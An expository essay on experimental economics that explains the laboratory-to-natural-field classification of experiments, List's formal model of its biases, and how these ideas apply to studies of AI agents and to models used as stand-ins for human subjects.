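# From laboratory to natural field experiments: classifying studies of AI agents

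## The four types of experiment and what counts as an AI agent study

In economics, an experiment is a study in which the researcher decides who gets which treatment, usually at random. A treatment can be anything that might change what people do, such as a price, a rule, or a particular wording. The researcher then compares the people who got the treatment with those who did not. The average treatment effect is how much the treatment changes the outcome, on average, for a given population and setting.

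Experimental economists sort experiments into four types. These range from the conventional laboratory experiment, in which students perform an abstract task in a room the researcher has set up, to the natural field experiment, in which people go about their ordinary business without knowing they are being studied. Researchers now also run experiments on AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a payment card. These studies differ in similar ways, including who or what the subject is, the setting, the stakes, and whether the subject can tell that it is in a study. Economists developed the classification for people, and it is easiest to learn from human experiments first.

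The University of Chicago economist John List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, counts a study as an experiment if the researcher controls who gets the treatment, wherever the study takes place and whoever takes part. Control matters because nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without a treatment, so every study of cause and effect needs a stand-in for the outcome that wasn't observed. An economist who uses wage records to study a new law has to argue that, without the law, the workers it covered would have fared like the workers it didn't. Random assignment gives an experimenter a comparable group from the start.

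### Why economists left the student laboratory

For decades, most economic experiments took place in university laboratories. Laboratories are attractive because researchers can set a market's demand and supply curves, which nobody can see in an ordinary market, and check whether prices settle where theory predicts. To do this, the researcher privately tells each buyer what an abstract token is worth and promises to pay that amount in cash, and privately tells each seller a cost. The payoff attached to the token is called an induced value, and it gives subjects a known reason to want the token. List cites a count in which academic papers using the method rose from almost none before the mid-1960s to more than 200 a year by 1998.

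The share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000, while field experiments have multiplied. Funding and cheap online data explain some of this shift. The rest comes from a doubt about human subjects that other sciences mostly avoid. Levitt and List (2008), in *Field Experiments in Economics*, retell Louis Pasteur's public trial of an anthrax vaccine, in which 25 vaccinated sheep lived and 25 unvaccinated sheep died. The sheep had not volunteered, and they did not behave differently because reporters were watching. A student in a laboratory has chosen to take part, faces an invented situation, and knows that somebody will examine the results, and any of these can change what the student does.

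Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, went further and questioned how much control the laboratory really gives. They argued that an artificial task may reduce control, because a subject who finds the instructions strange will supply some context from memory, and the researcher does not know which context. For example, in the one-shot games that economists use to measure generosity, the researcher rules out any future meeting between the players so that they cannot benefit later from being kind. But people have spent their lives in repeated dealings and may carry those habits into the laboratory. Economists disagree about how much these habits explain the players' choices. Some, including Ernst Fehr and Herbert Gintis, interpret the same choices as real generosity.

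Harrison and List proposed six factors for judging how field-like an experiment is. A baseball card dealer is a convenient example because several of the best-known studies took place at card shows.

1. The subject pool: students, or people who trade cards for a living.
2. The information that subjects bring to the task. A dealer arrives knowing what a worn corner does to a price.
3. The commodity: a token with an induced value, or an actual card.
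4. The task or trading rules: written offers that a monitor carries across a room, or two people talking over a table.
5. The stakes: a small payment for an hour's attendance, or the takings of a business.
6. The environment in which the subjects operate: a classroom, or the floor of the show.

A researcher can change one factor and hold the others fixed, for example by giving students real cards or dealers abstract tokens. Awareness of being studied has no separate entry in the list of factors, although it distinguishes the last two of the four types. In the 2026 paper, List reduces the scheme to three features (who the subjects are, what environment they act in, and whether they know about the study) and builds a formal model on them.

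### The four types

| Type | Subjects | Task, goods and stakes | Do subjects know they are in a study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional laboratory experiment | A convenient pool, usually students | An abstract task, with rules and payoffs set by the researcher | Yes |
| Artefactual field experiment | People from the population of interest | A laboratory-style task | Yes |
| Framed field experiment | People from the population of interest | Real goods, tasks or information | Yes |
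| Natural field experiment | People from the population of interest, doing what they ordinarily do | Those of ordinary life | No |

The dictator game is one of the simplest conventional laboratory experiments. One subject receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger who has no say. A purely selfish player gives nothing. According to List, 60 to 80 percent of subjects in standard versions give something. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues hid the players' choices even from the experimenter, people still shared in about 40 percent of cases. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) kept this complete anonymity but had the dictators earn the money first. About 95 percent of them gave nothing, though List puts the figure at over 95 percent.

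Even within the laboratory, generosity in the game depended heavily on where the money came from, and other details of the set-up matter nearly as much. When List added an option to take money from the other player, giving fell sharply, even though all the original options to give were still there. Other researchers ran a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, under two names. Cooperation was half as common in the "Wall Street Game" as in the "Community Game".

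An artefactual field experiment keeps the invented task of a laboratory experiment but changes the people who perform it. Suppose several firms bid for an oil lease that is worth the same to all of them, though none knows exactly how much. The firm that overestimates the value most tends to bid highest, so it wins and overpays. Students in laboratory auctions consistently make this mistake, known as the winner's curse. In a 2008 study that List recounts, Glenn Harrison and List put professional bidders into constructed auctions. The professionals also overpaid when the format was unfamiliar, but they avoided the curse when it matched the auctions they knew from work. Replacing students with experts was not enough, because the expertise helped only when the task resembled the one where the experts had gained it.

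Subjects can also bring their own meaning to an abstract game. Levitt and List describe a project by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who took nearly identical games to fifteen small-scale communities and found that behaviour varied enormously. One community, the Orma, gave generously in the public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot. They recognised it as a version of the *harambee*, a collection that households make for a road or a school. Harrison and List could not agree on whether such a study counts as a field experiment, and chose the word "artefactual", meaning artificial, as a compromise.

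A framed field experiment uses the real goods. List and David Lucking-Reiley recruited people at a card show for auctions in which two bidders competed for two cards. Each bidder named a price for a first card and a price for a second. Under one set of rules, both cards sold at the third-highest of the four bids. A bidder's second bid could then set the price of that bidder's own first card, so bidders had a reason to keep it low. Under the other rules, known as a Vickrey auction, winners paid the amount of the rival bids they had displaced, which removed that reason. Second bids were lower under the first set of rules, as theory predicts. First bids should have been equal under both sets of rules but were higher under the first, which nobody had predicted. Later laboratory experiments confirmed the finding.

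The bidders knew they were in an experiment, so the auctions belong to the same class as some far larger studies. Levitt and List count government trials of social policy as framed field experiments. The New Jersey income maintenance experiment, which began in 1968, varied a guaranteed income and the rate at which earnings reduced it across roughly 1,300 households for three years. The families filled in a questionnaire every three months, so they would have known they were being studied.

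The most useful example of a natural field experiment is List (2005), *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, which reached that design in stages. It examined gift exchange, the tendency of sellers to provide better goods in return for a generous price when nothing compels them to. The first stage took place in a room next to a sportscard show. Five dealers acted as sellers and five collectors as buyers, separated by a divider. A buyer wrote down a price between $5 and $80, and the seller then chose a quality, with higher quality costing the seller more. A selfish seller would always choose the lowest quality, and a buyer who foresaw this would offer $5. The average offer was $28.40, and quality rose with price, much as it does among students.

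A later stage used real cards. In an experimental market, buyers offered 30 dealers either $20 or $65 for a 1990 Frank Thomas card, asking for the very best condition at the higher price and one grade below it at the lower. Dealers again showed gift exchange, supplying better cards for the higher price. List then sent buyers onto the show floor to make the same two offers. They visited each of 50 dealers twice, and the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. A professional grading company assessed every card. The higher price brought a better card only from local dealers, who might expect to meet the buyer again, while price and quality were unrelated among dealers from elsewhere.

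A parallel test with old event tickets suggests why. No company graded tickets until June 2003. Before the main grading company announced its plans that April, even local dealers gave no better ticket for a higher price, but after the announcement they did. The change came before the company published its criteria, so it probably didn't happen because dealers had learned how to judge a ticket. Local dealers seem to have been protecting their reputations, and to have done so only once a customer could check a ticket's quality.

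The last step, from the experimental market to the show floor, changed more than one thing. Dealers had agreed to come to the experimental market, whereas those on the floor were at their own tables and had no chance to decline. The comparison therefore doesn't show that being watched caused the whole difference, although several earlier changes to the laboratory set-up had little effect. List paid the buyers to take part, so they knew about the experiment, but it still counts as a natural field experiment because the dealers were its subjects.

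### A spectrum and not a ranking

The four types are ordered by how close an experiment comes to ordinary life, not by how much one can learn from it. List recalls a referee in the early 1990s who advised rejecting a field study because experiments are best done in the laboratory, and a recent one who called field experiments the preferred approach but still advised rejection. A study of discrimination that Levitt and List describe illustrates why the order is not a ranking.

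In a natural field experiment in an actual marketplace, List found that members of minorities received worse initial and final offers than others did. The offers fitted three explanations: traders might dislike minorities, minority buyers and sellers might bargain less well, or traders might be using their beliefs about the group to guess what an individual would accept, which economists call statistical discrimination. To tell these apart, List had to construct situations in which they would lead to different behaviour. He did this in artefactual and framed field experiments with induced values, and found that the cause was statistical discrimination.

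The types are still not interchangeable. Someone who wants to know what a price rise will do in a working market needs an estimate from a similar setting, which a dictator game does not provide. List defends laboratory experiments in the 2026 paper, but he has also argued for running more natural field experiments when results fail to carry over from one place to another.

The types also have no sharp boundaries between them. Coppock and Green (2015) contrast two studies of voting. In one, researchers paid undergraduates according to the outcome of an election held in the laboratory and recorded their votes about 90 seconds after the treatment. In the other, registered voters received mail from a real candidate during a state campaign. Many designs are possible between these two, and an experiment may resemble a field experiment on one of Harrison and List's six factors but not on another.

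List argues that online experiments fit within the four existing types. A decision task on Prolific or Mechanical Turk, websites where people do small jobs for pay, is a laboratory experiment with a different convenient pool of participants. The same task given to professional traders recruited through LinkedIn is an artefactual field experiment. Amazon or Uber runs a natural field experiment when it shows two versions of a page to customers who have come to buy something. The book chapter *Two dimensions of experiments* similarly treats laboratory versus field and analog versus digital as separate questions.

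The label "lab-in-the-field" causes more confusion because researchers use it for two types of experiment. Some take a standard laboratory game to a village and have farmers play it, which is an artefactual field experiment. Others study farmers making real planting decisions on a plot of land, which is a framed field experiment. List proposes keeping the label and adding the type after it.

### The parts of an AI agent study

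An AI agent does all its work through a computer, so using a computer doesn't determine where a study falls on the spectrum from laboratory to natural field experiments. Classifying the study requires knowing its components.

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a large language model such as Claude or GPT, a program trained on a vast amount of text that takes text in and produces text in reply. On its own, it cannot look up a price or send a message, and it keeps no record of what it did an hour ago. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools. A tool is anything the scaffold can operate for the model, such as a browser, an email account or a payment card.

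Suppose a collector asks an agent to buy a 1990 Frank Thomas card for no more than $65. The scaffold passes the request to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a command to search a marketplace. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then drafts a message to a seller, the scaffold sends it, and the seller answers. These steps repeat until the agent has paid for a card or given up. The scaffold can log every step for the researcher to read.

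The collector in this example is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The seller is a counterparty, meaning anyone the agent deals with, whether customer, supplier or rival, human or simulated. A researcher could randomise almost any part of the arrangement, such as which model runs, how the instructions describe the principal's wishes, whether the agent holds the payment card or must ask before it spends, or the seller's opening price. The same model can act differently under a different scaffold, so a result applies to the model and scaffold together.

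An AI agent study is one whose outcome is what such an agent does over a series of steps. A researcher can learn something about a model by giving it a questionnaire or having it play a single dictator game in one reply, but neither involves an agent in this sense. Not every agent study is an experiment. Some researchers give one agent one long task and read the log closely, with no second condition to compare. These studies assign no treatment, so there is no average treatment effect to estimate, but researchers can still ask who the subject was, in what setting it acted, what the stakes were, and whether it could tell that it was in a study.

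Researchers can study an agent in several kinds of setting, and can combine them. A sandbox is a computing environment cut off from other systems, and is meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. A simulated counterparty is a program, often a second language model, that plays the customer, supplier or rival. A live platform is a public service, such as a marketplace or a social network, where the agent interacts with people and firms who are there for their own reasons.

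## A formal model of the four types

If researchers test the same treatment with all four types of experiment and get four different answers, the answers could differ because of the people, the setting, or the subjects' knowledge that they are being studied. In the 2026 paper, List gives each of these sources its own term in a standard economic model of choice. In this model, a person takes the available action with the highest utility, which is the overall value they place on the result. Moving from one type of experiment to another changes who is choosing, what they can choose, or how much they care about each consequence.

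### Three switches and one formula

The model has three switches, each set to 0 or 1.

- S is 1 if the subjects come from the population of interest and 0 if they come from a convenient pool.
- E is 1 if the environment is the natural one, with the actions, goods and stakes people ordinarily face, and 0 if the researcher constructed it.
- A is 1 if the subjects know that somebody is studying their behaviour and 0 if they do not.

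A person's utility from an action is

U = (1 − ψ(A)) · π + ψ(A) · M

Here π (pi) is the income or other market payoff from the action. M is the moral or social-image payoff, which comes from doing the right thing or looking good to others. The weight on M is ψ (psi), a number between 0 and 1, and the weight on π is 1 − ψ. Both payoffs depend on the action, the treatment and the environment. The market payoff also depends on the person's type, θ (theta), which covers preferences, beliefs, constraints, experience and alternatives. S works through θ, so it does not appear in the formula. For example, students and card dealers are different mixtures of types.

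The crucial assumption is that ψ(0) is smaller than ψ(1), meaning that people who know about the study put more weight on M and less on income.

This can change the result of an experiment, as a hypothetical example shows. A card dealer can send a buyer a clean card or a worn one, and the clean card costs $10 more to supply. Sending the clean card also brings a moral payoff, M, worth $15 if the buyer offered a generous price and $5 if the buyer offered a low one. The dealer sends the clean card whenever ψ × M is more than (1 − ψ) × $10. If ψ is 0.5 when the dealer knows about the study, the extra cost counts for $5, and the moral payoff counts for $7.50 after a generous offer and $2.50 after a low one, so only a generous buyer gets the clean card. If ψ is 0.2 when the dealer does not know about the study, the extra cost counts for $8 and the moral payoff for at most $3, so the dealer sends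 the worn card either way and the effect of a generous price is zero.

An older version of the formula appears in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007), the paper that started a long dispute about laboratory evidence. In that version, utility is a moral payoff plus a wealth payoff. The moral payoff depends on the stakes, the strength of the social norm against the action, and how closely others are watching. If a choice has no moral side, such as picking between a stock index and a bond index, being watched should make no difference. The same is true in the 2026 model when every action brings the same M.

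Some experiments support the idea that scrutiny matters. Levitt and List report that when Hoffman and colleagues hid dictators' choices from the experimenter, the share who gave away at least $3 of their $10 fell from 46 to 16 percent. Data from two other research teams cast doubt on this result. In a different study, the share of people who gave something rose from 55 to 88 percent when the computer screen showed a picture of a pair of eyes.

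However, the subjects in all these games knew they were in an experiment, so A was 1 throughout, but they felt more closely watched in some games than in others. In the formula, ψ depends only on A, so it shouldn't have changed. List interprets the dictator games of Cherry and colleagues, in which almost nobody gave away earned money under full anonymity, partly as a fall in ψ. That interpretation makes sense only if ψ can vary while A stays at 1, so scrutiny is more a matter of degree than all-or-nothing. Whether an AI agent has anything like ψ is a separate question.

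### Who agrees to take part

When subjects know about a study, they can usually refuse to join it. In the model, a person takes part only if

Pr(treated) · U(treated) + Pr(untreated) · U(untreated) − C + W ≥ U(Ω)

The first two terms are the utility the person expects with and without the treatment, each multiplied by its probability. C is the cost of taking part, such as time and travel, W is the payment for turning up, and Ω (omega) is the best alternative.

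Suppose two parents are deciding whether to join a trial of a preschool programme. Half the participants get a place, taking part costs $15 and pays $10, and each parent has an alternative worth $12. The first parent values a place at $40, so joining is worth 0.5 × 40 − 15 + 10 = $15, and she joins. The second values a place at $20, so joining is worth only $5, and he stays out. If the payment were $20, both would join.

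Random assignment among the parents who joined gives a fair comparison, but only for parents like them. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, call the resulting error treatment-specific selection bias and illustrate it with Head Start, a US preschool programme. Comparing children in the programme with children outside it is misleading because the parents who sign up may care more about education, and their children might have done better anyway. Randomising among applicants solves that problem, but if the applicants are also the families whose children benefit most from the programme, the estimate will be too high for everyone else.

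The direction of the error is hard to guess in advance. Some of the card dealers List invited to the laboratory declined, and he later observed them on the show floor without their knowledge. They were less generous there than the dealers who had accepted, which suggests that volunteers are unusually generous, although the groups were too small to rule out chance. Yet Eckel and Grossman found that students who volunteered for a dictator game gave less than students who played because their class was asked to.

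In a natural field experiment nobody receives an invitation, so the participation condition never applies.

### Four averages and four wedges

In the model, a person chooses the best available action both with and without the treatment, so the treatment's effect on that person can depend on any of the three switches. Each type of experiment estimates the average effect among the people it includes, at one setting of the switches.

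| Type | S | E | A | Whose effects enter the average | Wedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional laboratory experiment | 0 | 0 | 1 | Members of a convenient pool who agree to take part | ΔS, ΔE, ΔA, ΔP |
| Artefactual field experiment | 1 | 0 | 1 | Members of the population of interest who agree | ΔE, ΔA, ΔP |
| Framed field experiment | 1 | 1 | 1 | Members of the population of interest who agree | ΔA, ΔP |
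| Natural field experiment | 1 | 1 | 0 | Everyone studied in the market, with no chance to decline | None |

List compares all four with a reference effect, written τ° (tau with a small circle). This is the average treatment effect for the population and market under study when people act in their natural environment, do not know about the study, and have had no chance to decline. The gap between the laboratory estimate and this reference is

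τ(lab) − τ° = ΔS + ΔE + ΔA + ΔP

Each term on the right is a wedge, the part of the gap due to one feature of the design. ΔS comes from studying the wrong population, ΔE from the constructed environment, ΔA from awareness, and ΔP from including only people who agreed to take part.

Each step from the laboratory to the field flips one switch, but the last step removes two wedges, not one as List writes. People who do not know about a study cannot decline it, so turning off awareness removes ΔA and ΔP together. A researcher who compares a framed with a natural field experiment therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from being watched and how much from who had agreed to take part. To separate them, the researcher could invite people to a framed experiment, record who accepts, and later include both those who accepted and those who declined in a natural one. The unaware effect for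 those who accepted minus the unaware effect for everyone would be ΔP, and the rest of the difference between the two experiments would be ΔA.

The step from the laboratory to the artefactual field experiment has a similar problem. Busy professionals and students decline to participate for different reasons, as List notes, so ΔP can change when the population does. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives ΔS alone only if participation distorts both by the same amount.

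### An invented example with numbers

Suppose a company wants to know whether telling its AI sales agent to check facts before stating them will reduce the share of messages that contain a false statement. The company runs all four types of experiment, with the agent in place of a person. List's model defines the outcome as the market payoff, but the subtraction works the same way for any outcome.

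| Type | Change in false statements, in percentage points | Difference from the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional laboratory experiment | −30 | ΔS = −30 − (−24) = −6 |
| Artefactual field experiment | −24 | ΔE = −24 − (−14) = −10 |
| Framed field experiment | −14 | ΔA + ΔP = −14 − (−6) = −8 |
| Natural field experiment | −6 | |

The total gap is −30 − (−6) = −24 points, which equals −6 − 10 − 8. The negative signs mean each feature made the instruction look more effective than it was. If the company had relied on the laboratory result, it would have expected five times the improvement it got.

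Now suppose this agent cannot decline, so ΔP is zero and awareness accounts for all 8 points of the last step. If the company repeats the laboratory experiment with the agent unaware of it and the effect is −26 points, then awareness accounts for only −30 − (−26) = −4 points in the laboratory.

| Order in which the company changes the switches | Awareness | Population and environment together | Total |
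|---|---|---|---|
| Population, environment, awareness | −8 | −16 | −24 |
| Awareness, then the other two | −4 | −20 | −24 |

Both calculations are correct. In this example, awareness has twice as large an effect in the natural setting with the population of interest as in the laboratory, so the size of its wedge depends on when the company removes awareness. We should expect this from the formula for utility, because ψ multiplies payoffs that depend on the environment, and the same change in ψ can therefore have a large effect in one environment and none in another. List defines ΔS as the average effect with S at 0 minus the average effect with S at 1, but doesn't specify where the other two switches should be. If a researcher moves one step at a time and keeps to one order, the terms always add up to the correct total, but the sizes of the awareness and population terms can change with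 the order.

Three switches have eight possible combinations, and the four types use only four of them. Studies with some of the other combinations are feasible. Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe had students play a laboratory game in which selfish choices imposed costs on the other players, and the students were reluctant to choose selfishly. When the researchers took diners from the same student population to a restaurant for a meal that posed a similar dilemma, they found no sign of cooperation. Levitt and List call the restaurant study a framed field experiment. But if students count as a convenient pool, it has S at 0 and E at 1, which fits none of the four types. That combination makes the study informative, because the environment changed from the laboratory game while the population stayed the same.

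### What the model assumes

List gives the reference effect and the natural field experiment the same formula, so the natural field experiment has no wedges by construction, as List acknowledges. The zero in the table therefore follows from the definition and doesn't measure how accurate natural field experiments have been. The result also assumes that the experiment meets the usual conditions for causal inference, which are harder to guarantee in a live market.

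The reference effect belongs to one population in one market at one time. List gives the example of a retailer that runs a natural field experiment on its customers in Atlanta in 2026. A policymaker who wants to know about Phoenix in 2030 needs a different number, which List writes as τ* (tau star). The distance from any estimate to that number has two parts. For the laboratory it is

τ(lab) − τ* = (ΔS + ΔE + ΔA + ΔP) + (τ° − τ*)

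and a natural field experiment removes only the part in the first brackets. Suppose the fact-checking instruction would change false statements by −20 points at a second company with different customers. The natural field experiment at the first company, with its estimate of −6, would be 14 points off. The artefactual one, at −24, would be only 4 points off. That would be luck, since errors in opposite directions happened to cancel, but it shows that an estimate without wedges can still be the worst of the four for somebody else's decision.

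The three switches are also much coarser than Harrison and List's six factors. S combines who the subjects are with what they already know, and E combines the other four factors, including the goods and the stakes. A study with real cards but artificial trading rules has to count as either constructed or natural, though it is partly both. If ΔE is −10 points, we can't tell whether the stakes or the rules made the difference.

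List has to add a fourth switch, V, to deal with surveys. It is 1 when the payoff is real and 0 when it is hypothetical. Somebody who tells an interviewer they would give $50 to charity pays nothing, so π drops out, but they still feel generous, so M remains. The model therefore implies that hypothetical answers overstate real behaviour most where morality matters most, and past studies do find a larger gap for charitable and public causes than for private goods. The extension works well, but it shows that the stakes, one of the six original factors, sometimes need their own switch.

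Some evidence suggests that the environment deserves more detail than the population. In an earlier paper on field experiments, List argued that, for many laboratory games, a representative environment matters more for generalising than a representative sample. List now cites Holzmeister and colleagues, who drew on 86 earlier studies of research methods and found that choices about design and analysis explained more of the variation in results than differences between populations did. This support is only indirect, because design in that sense covers more than E. Populations can also matter. In trust games in Costa Rica, chief executives were considerably more trusting and more trustworthy than students.

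### Is the field better than the laboratory?

The dispute over laboratory evidence is largely about how big the wedges are and when they matter. Levitt and List argued in 2007 that five things besides money influence behaviour in the laboratory: moral concerns, scrutiny, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. Each can differ between the laboratory and ordinary life, and in games about generosity they expected most of these differences to make people look kinder than they are.

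They also cited Benz and Meier, who compared how the same people gave to charity inside and outside the laboratory. People who had never given to the charities before the experiment gave them 60 percent of their laboratory money. In another study they cited, of a British fruit farm where one worker's higher output reduced the others' pay, workers picked less for each other's sake only when their co-workers could see how much they picked. If they simply cared about each other, one would expect them to do so even when unobserved.

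Levitt and List accepted that an artificial setting can be ideal for a first test of a theory, and that the results of such a test may not need to generalise. Al-Ubaydli and List describe Levitt and List's position as one about precision: laboratories are good at showing the direction of an effect but poor at measuring its size.

Colin Camerer, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, defended laboratory experiments in a chapter called *The Promise and Success of Lab–Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*, which circulated for several years before it was published in 2015. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), an online essay about the exchange, the chapter responds to three publications by Levitt and List and focuses on one of them.

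Camerer distinguished two views of what experiments are for. On the "policy view", an experiment should predict what will happen in a particular setting outside the laboratory, and a laboratory result that does not carry over has failed. On the "scientific view", which Camerer preferred, every experiment adds evidence about how incentives, rules and information affect behaviour in general. A shop or a card show is then just one more setting, and laboratory results need not match what happens there. Camerer also argued that features such as being observed need not spoil a comparison with the field, and that results usually agreed when researchers had closely matched a laboratory experiment to a field setting.

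Falk and Heckman (2009) argued that applying a result to a new setting requires an assumption about how the treatment interacts with everything else that changes. They saw no reason why that assumption should be safer for a result from the field than for one from the lab.

Al-Ubaydli and List replied that the answer depends on how far one is willing to generalise. If results carry over to very different settings, neither laboratory nor natural field experiments are clearly better. If they carry over only to similar settings, natural field experiments are more useful, because the settings most like a real market are other real markets, while those most like a laboratory are mostly artificial. If results don't carry over at all, we have at least learned about one real setting from a natural field experiment.

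There is evidence on both sides. In Vernon Smith's laboratory markets, prices and quantities quickly came close to what competitive theory predicts, and List later found a similar tendency among traders bargaining face to face in an actual market. But in fundraising experiments by Rondeau and List, the laboratory and field results differed. In the laboratory, they found little sign that announcing a large gift from a lead donor increased other people's giving. They then wrote to 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada, an environmental charity, and found that such announcements worked well. This casts some doubt on the idea that laboratory experiments at least get the direction of an effect right, since the two experiments differed on whether the announcement had much effect at all.

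Al-Ubaydli and List's argument is valid, but much of its conclusion comes from their explicit premise that economists care more about natural settings than artificial ones. Someone who holds Camerer's scientific view can reject that premise when testing a theory, but someone setting next year's prices can't easily do so. The two sides are partly answering different questions, and the reply doesn't show how often laboratory results fail to carry over.

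Defenders of the laboratory often say that it offers more control. List answers that laboratories control the environment but not the sample, because subjects decide whether to come, while a natural field experiment takes the environment as it is and includes whoever is there. Controlling the environment does allow some research that is impossible in the field. Al-Ubaydli and List point out that a researcher can vary interest rates in a small laboratory economy to see what happens to inflation, but cannot do that to a country. And if a theory fails in a field auction, either its account of how people behave or its assumptions about what bidders know and want may be wrong. In a laboratory, the researcher can set what bidders know and want, and so test the account of behaviour alone. List's 2026 paper accordingly treats laboratory and field experiments as complements, a more conciliatory position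 than the one many readers took from the 2007 papers.

If field experiments generalise better, it matters how far researchers try to generalise from them. *Scientific Inference from Field and Laboratory Economic Experiments* (Tan, Zhao and Zizzo, 2023), a University of Queensland discussion paper, examined 520 experimental papers from 21 leading economics journals in 2018 and 2019. It compared each paper's main claims with its data on five points: the subjects' profession, age and gender, the country, and the asset involved (such as money, health or effort). A paper matched on country, for example, if it limited its claims to the country where the experiment took place.

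Only 23 percent of the natural field experiments matched on three or more of the five points, as did around 20 percent of artefactual and framed field experiments and just one of the 314 papers based on conventional laboratory experiments. Field experiments matched least often on country, in no more than about 16 percent of papers of any type. One study paid primary school teachers in Uganda according to locally monitored performance and drew conclusions about this kind of pay in general. Another tested teaching software in Indian middle schools and limited its claims to that programme, so it matched on profession, country and asset.

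The 23 percent is probably somewhat too low, because Tan and colleagues often could not determine whether a paper matched on age or gender and counted those cases as failures. But when they left out age and gender, only about one in ten natural field experiments matched on all three remaining points.

These figures describe what researchers claimed and don't show that the claims were wrong. Tan and colleagues stress that going beyond the data is a normal part of science and often justified. In the model's notation, most papers based on natural field experiments estimated τ° and then drew conclusions about τ*. Choosing a natural field experiment doesn't justify that inference, so these papers needed a further argument for it, just as laboratory studies do.

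## Who the subject is when an AI agent is studied

In a study of card dealers, the subjects are clearly the dealers. In a study of an AI agent that buys cards from dealers, the subject could be the agent, the dealers or both. In other studies, a model plays the part of a dealer so that the researcher can learn about real dealers. These aims require different evidence, and the same experiment can be one type for the agent and another for the people who interact with it.

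### Models as stand-ins for people

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, use models to imitate people. They call these models *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational person of economic theory. One experiment starts from a 1986 survey in which about 82 percent of people thought it unfair for a hardware shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. The researchers asked GPT-4 the same question, told it to answer as a socialist, a libertarian or someone in between, and varied the new price from $16 to $100. The model generally rated larger increases as less fair, and was harsher when it answered as someone on the left.

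Horton and colleagues say they want to learn about people, not the models, and that any result still needs to be confirmed with human data. They consider the method closer to economic theory than to data collection, and suggest using it to try out an experiment cheaply before paying human subjects. *Representation Without Control* (2026) cautions that simulations reproduce human findings much better in some fields than in others, and that the answers vary too little from one simulated person to the next. A model can also give a human-looking answer through a process that may be nothing like the human one.

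In List's model, S is 0 for such a study, because the population of interest is human and no AI model belongs to it. S is still 0 when the study copies a field experiment. Horton randomly assigned minimum wages to employers in an online labour market, and found that they shifted towards more productive workers. In the simulated version, 43 AI models took the place of employers and chose between two applicants for a dishwashing job, one with a year's experience and one with none. When a $15 minimum wage raised the lower wage requests, the models picked the experienced applicant more often, which agrees with the field result.

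The same 5,000 or so hiring decisions would mean something different to a company that lets a model choose whom to hire. The company cares about what the models decide, whether or not human employers would have chosen the same way. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires researchers to show that a model's answers match data from a defined human population if they claim that the model simulates people, but not if they only describe its behaviour.

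### One study can be of several types

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recruited 2,234 people through Prolific and randomly gave each a human or an AI partner. Each pair made advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared online workspace that the researchers had built. The AI agent could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything its human partner could except submit an ad. Ju and Aral then ran the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times.

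The study has three parties, and each needs its own classification.

| Party | What it did | Type of experiment for that party |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants | Made ads on a research platform, knowing they were in a study | Conventional laboratory experiment, with an unusually realistic task |
| AI agent | Worked on the same ads, on a platform built for research | Conventional laboratory experiment |
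| X users | Saw the ads, and clicked or didn't, while using X as usual | Natural field experiment, provided nobody told them about the study |

Participants with an AI partner produced 50 percent more ads each. Their ads had better text but worse images, and ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well on X overall. The 50 percent figure is a laboratory estimate from people who agreed to take part, knew about the study, and mostly don't make ads for a living. The click rates come from people who were simply using X. Calling the whole project a field experiment, as its subtitle does, could lead a reader to trust the 50 percent figure as much as the click rates. Ju and Aral call the ad-making stage the lab portion.

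*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes a later experiment on the same platform, in which 1,258 people made ads with AI agents to see how the match between the human's and the agent's personality affected the work. Another 1,168 people rated the ads, and the researchers then ran 1,152 of the ads on X. The raters knew they were judging ads for a study, so their ratings are a different kind of evidence from clicks on X, even for the same ad.

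Human subjects may also know they are in a study without realising that their partner is an AI. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people who did realise this wrote more about the task and less about personal matters. The switch A in List's model covers only whether subjects know about the study, so a researcher has to record separately whether they know they are dealing with an AI.

### Classifying by the AI instead of the subjects

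Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, propose their own four types, based on the AI that the human subjects encounter. They ask three questions in order.

1. Is the AI only a label? If so, it is a conceptual AI experiment. An example is a survey asking what a self-driving car should do when it must hit somebody.
2. Did somebody develop the AI only for a study? If so, it is a stylized AI experiment. In one, an algorithm took a worker's place on a small assembly line and worked at the speed of an average person.
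3. Does the experiment take place in a controlled environment? If so, it is a quasi-natural AI experiment. In one, consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 on tasks that resembled their work.

If the answer to all three questions is no, the study is a natural AI experiment. For example, a Chinese financial company had a chatbot make sales calls to its customers. The chatbot sold as much as the best human workers, but sales fell by about 80 percent when it told customers it was a chatbot.

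The second question is the core of the scheme. Alekseev and Strobel care about how sophisticated the AI is, but judging that directly is subjective and requires technical detail. They reason that companies rarely build commercial systems just for a study, and that algorithms built for a study are rarely as sophisticated.

Alekseev and Strobel acknowledge that the classification of the AI can differ from the classification of the study, so a researcher can report both. In one of their borderline cases, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired freelance recruiters to screen job applications with the help of algorithms of different quality. It was a field experiment because the recruiters were doing recruiting work. Alekseev and Strobel still call it a stylized AI experiment, because the algorithms came from a related study and nobody meant to use them for real hiring.

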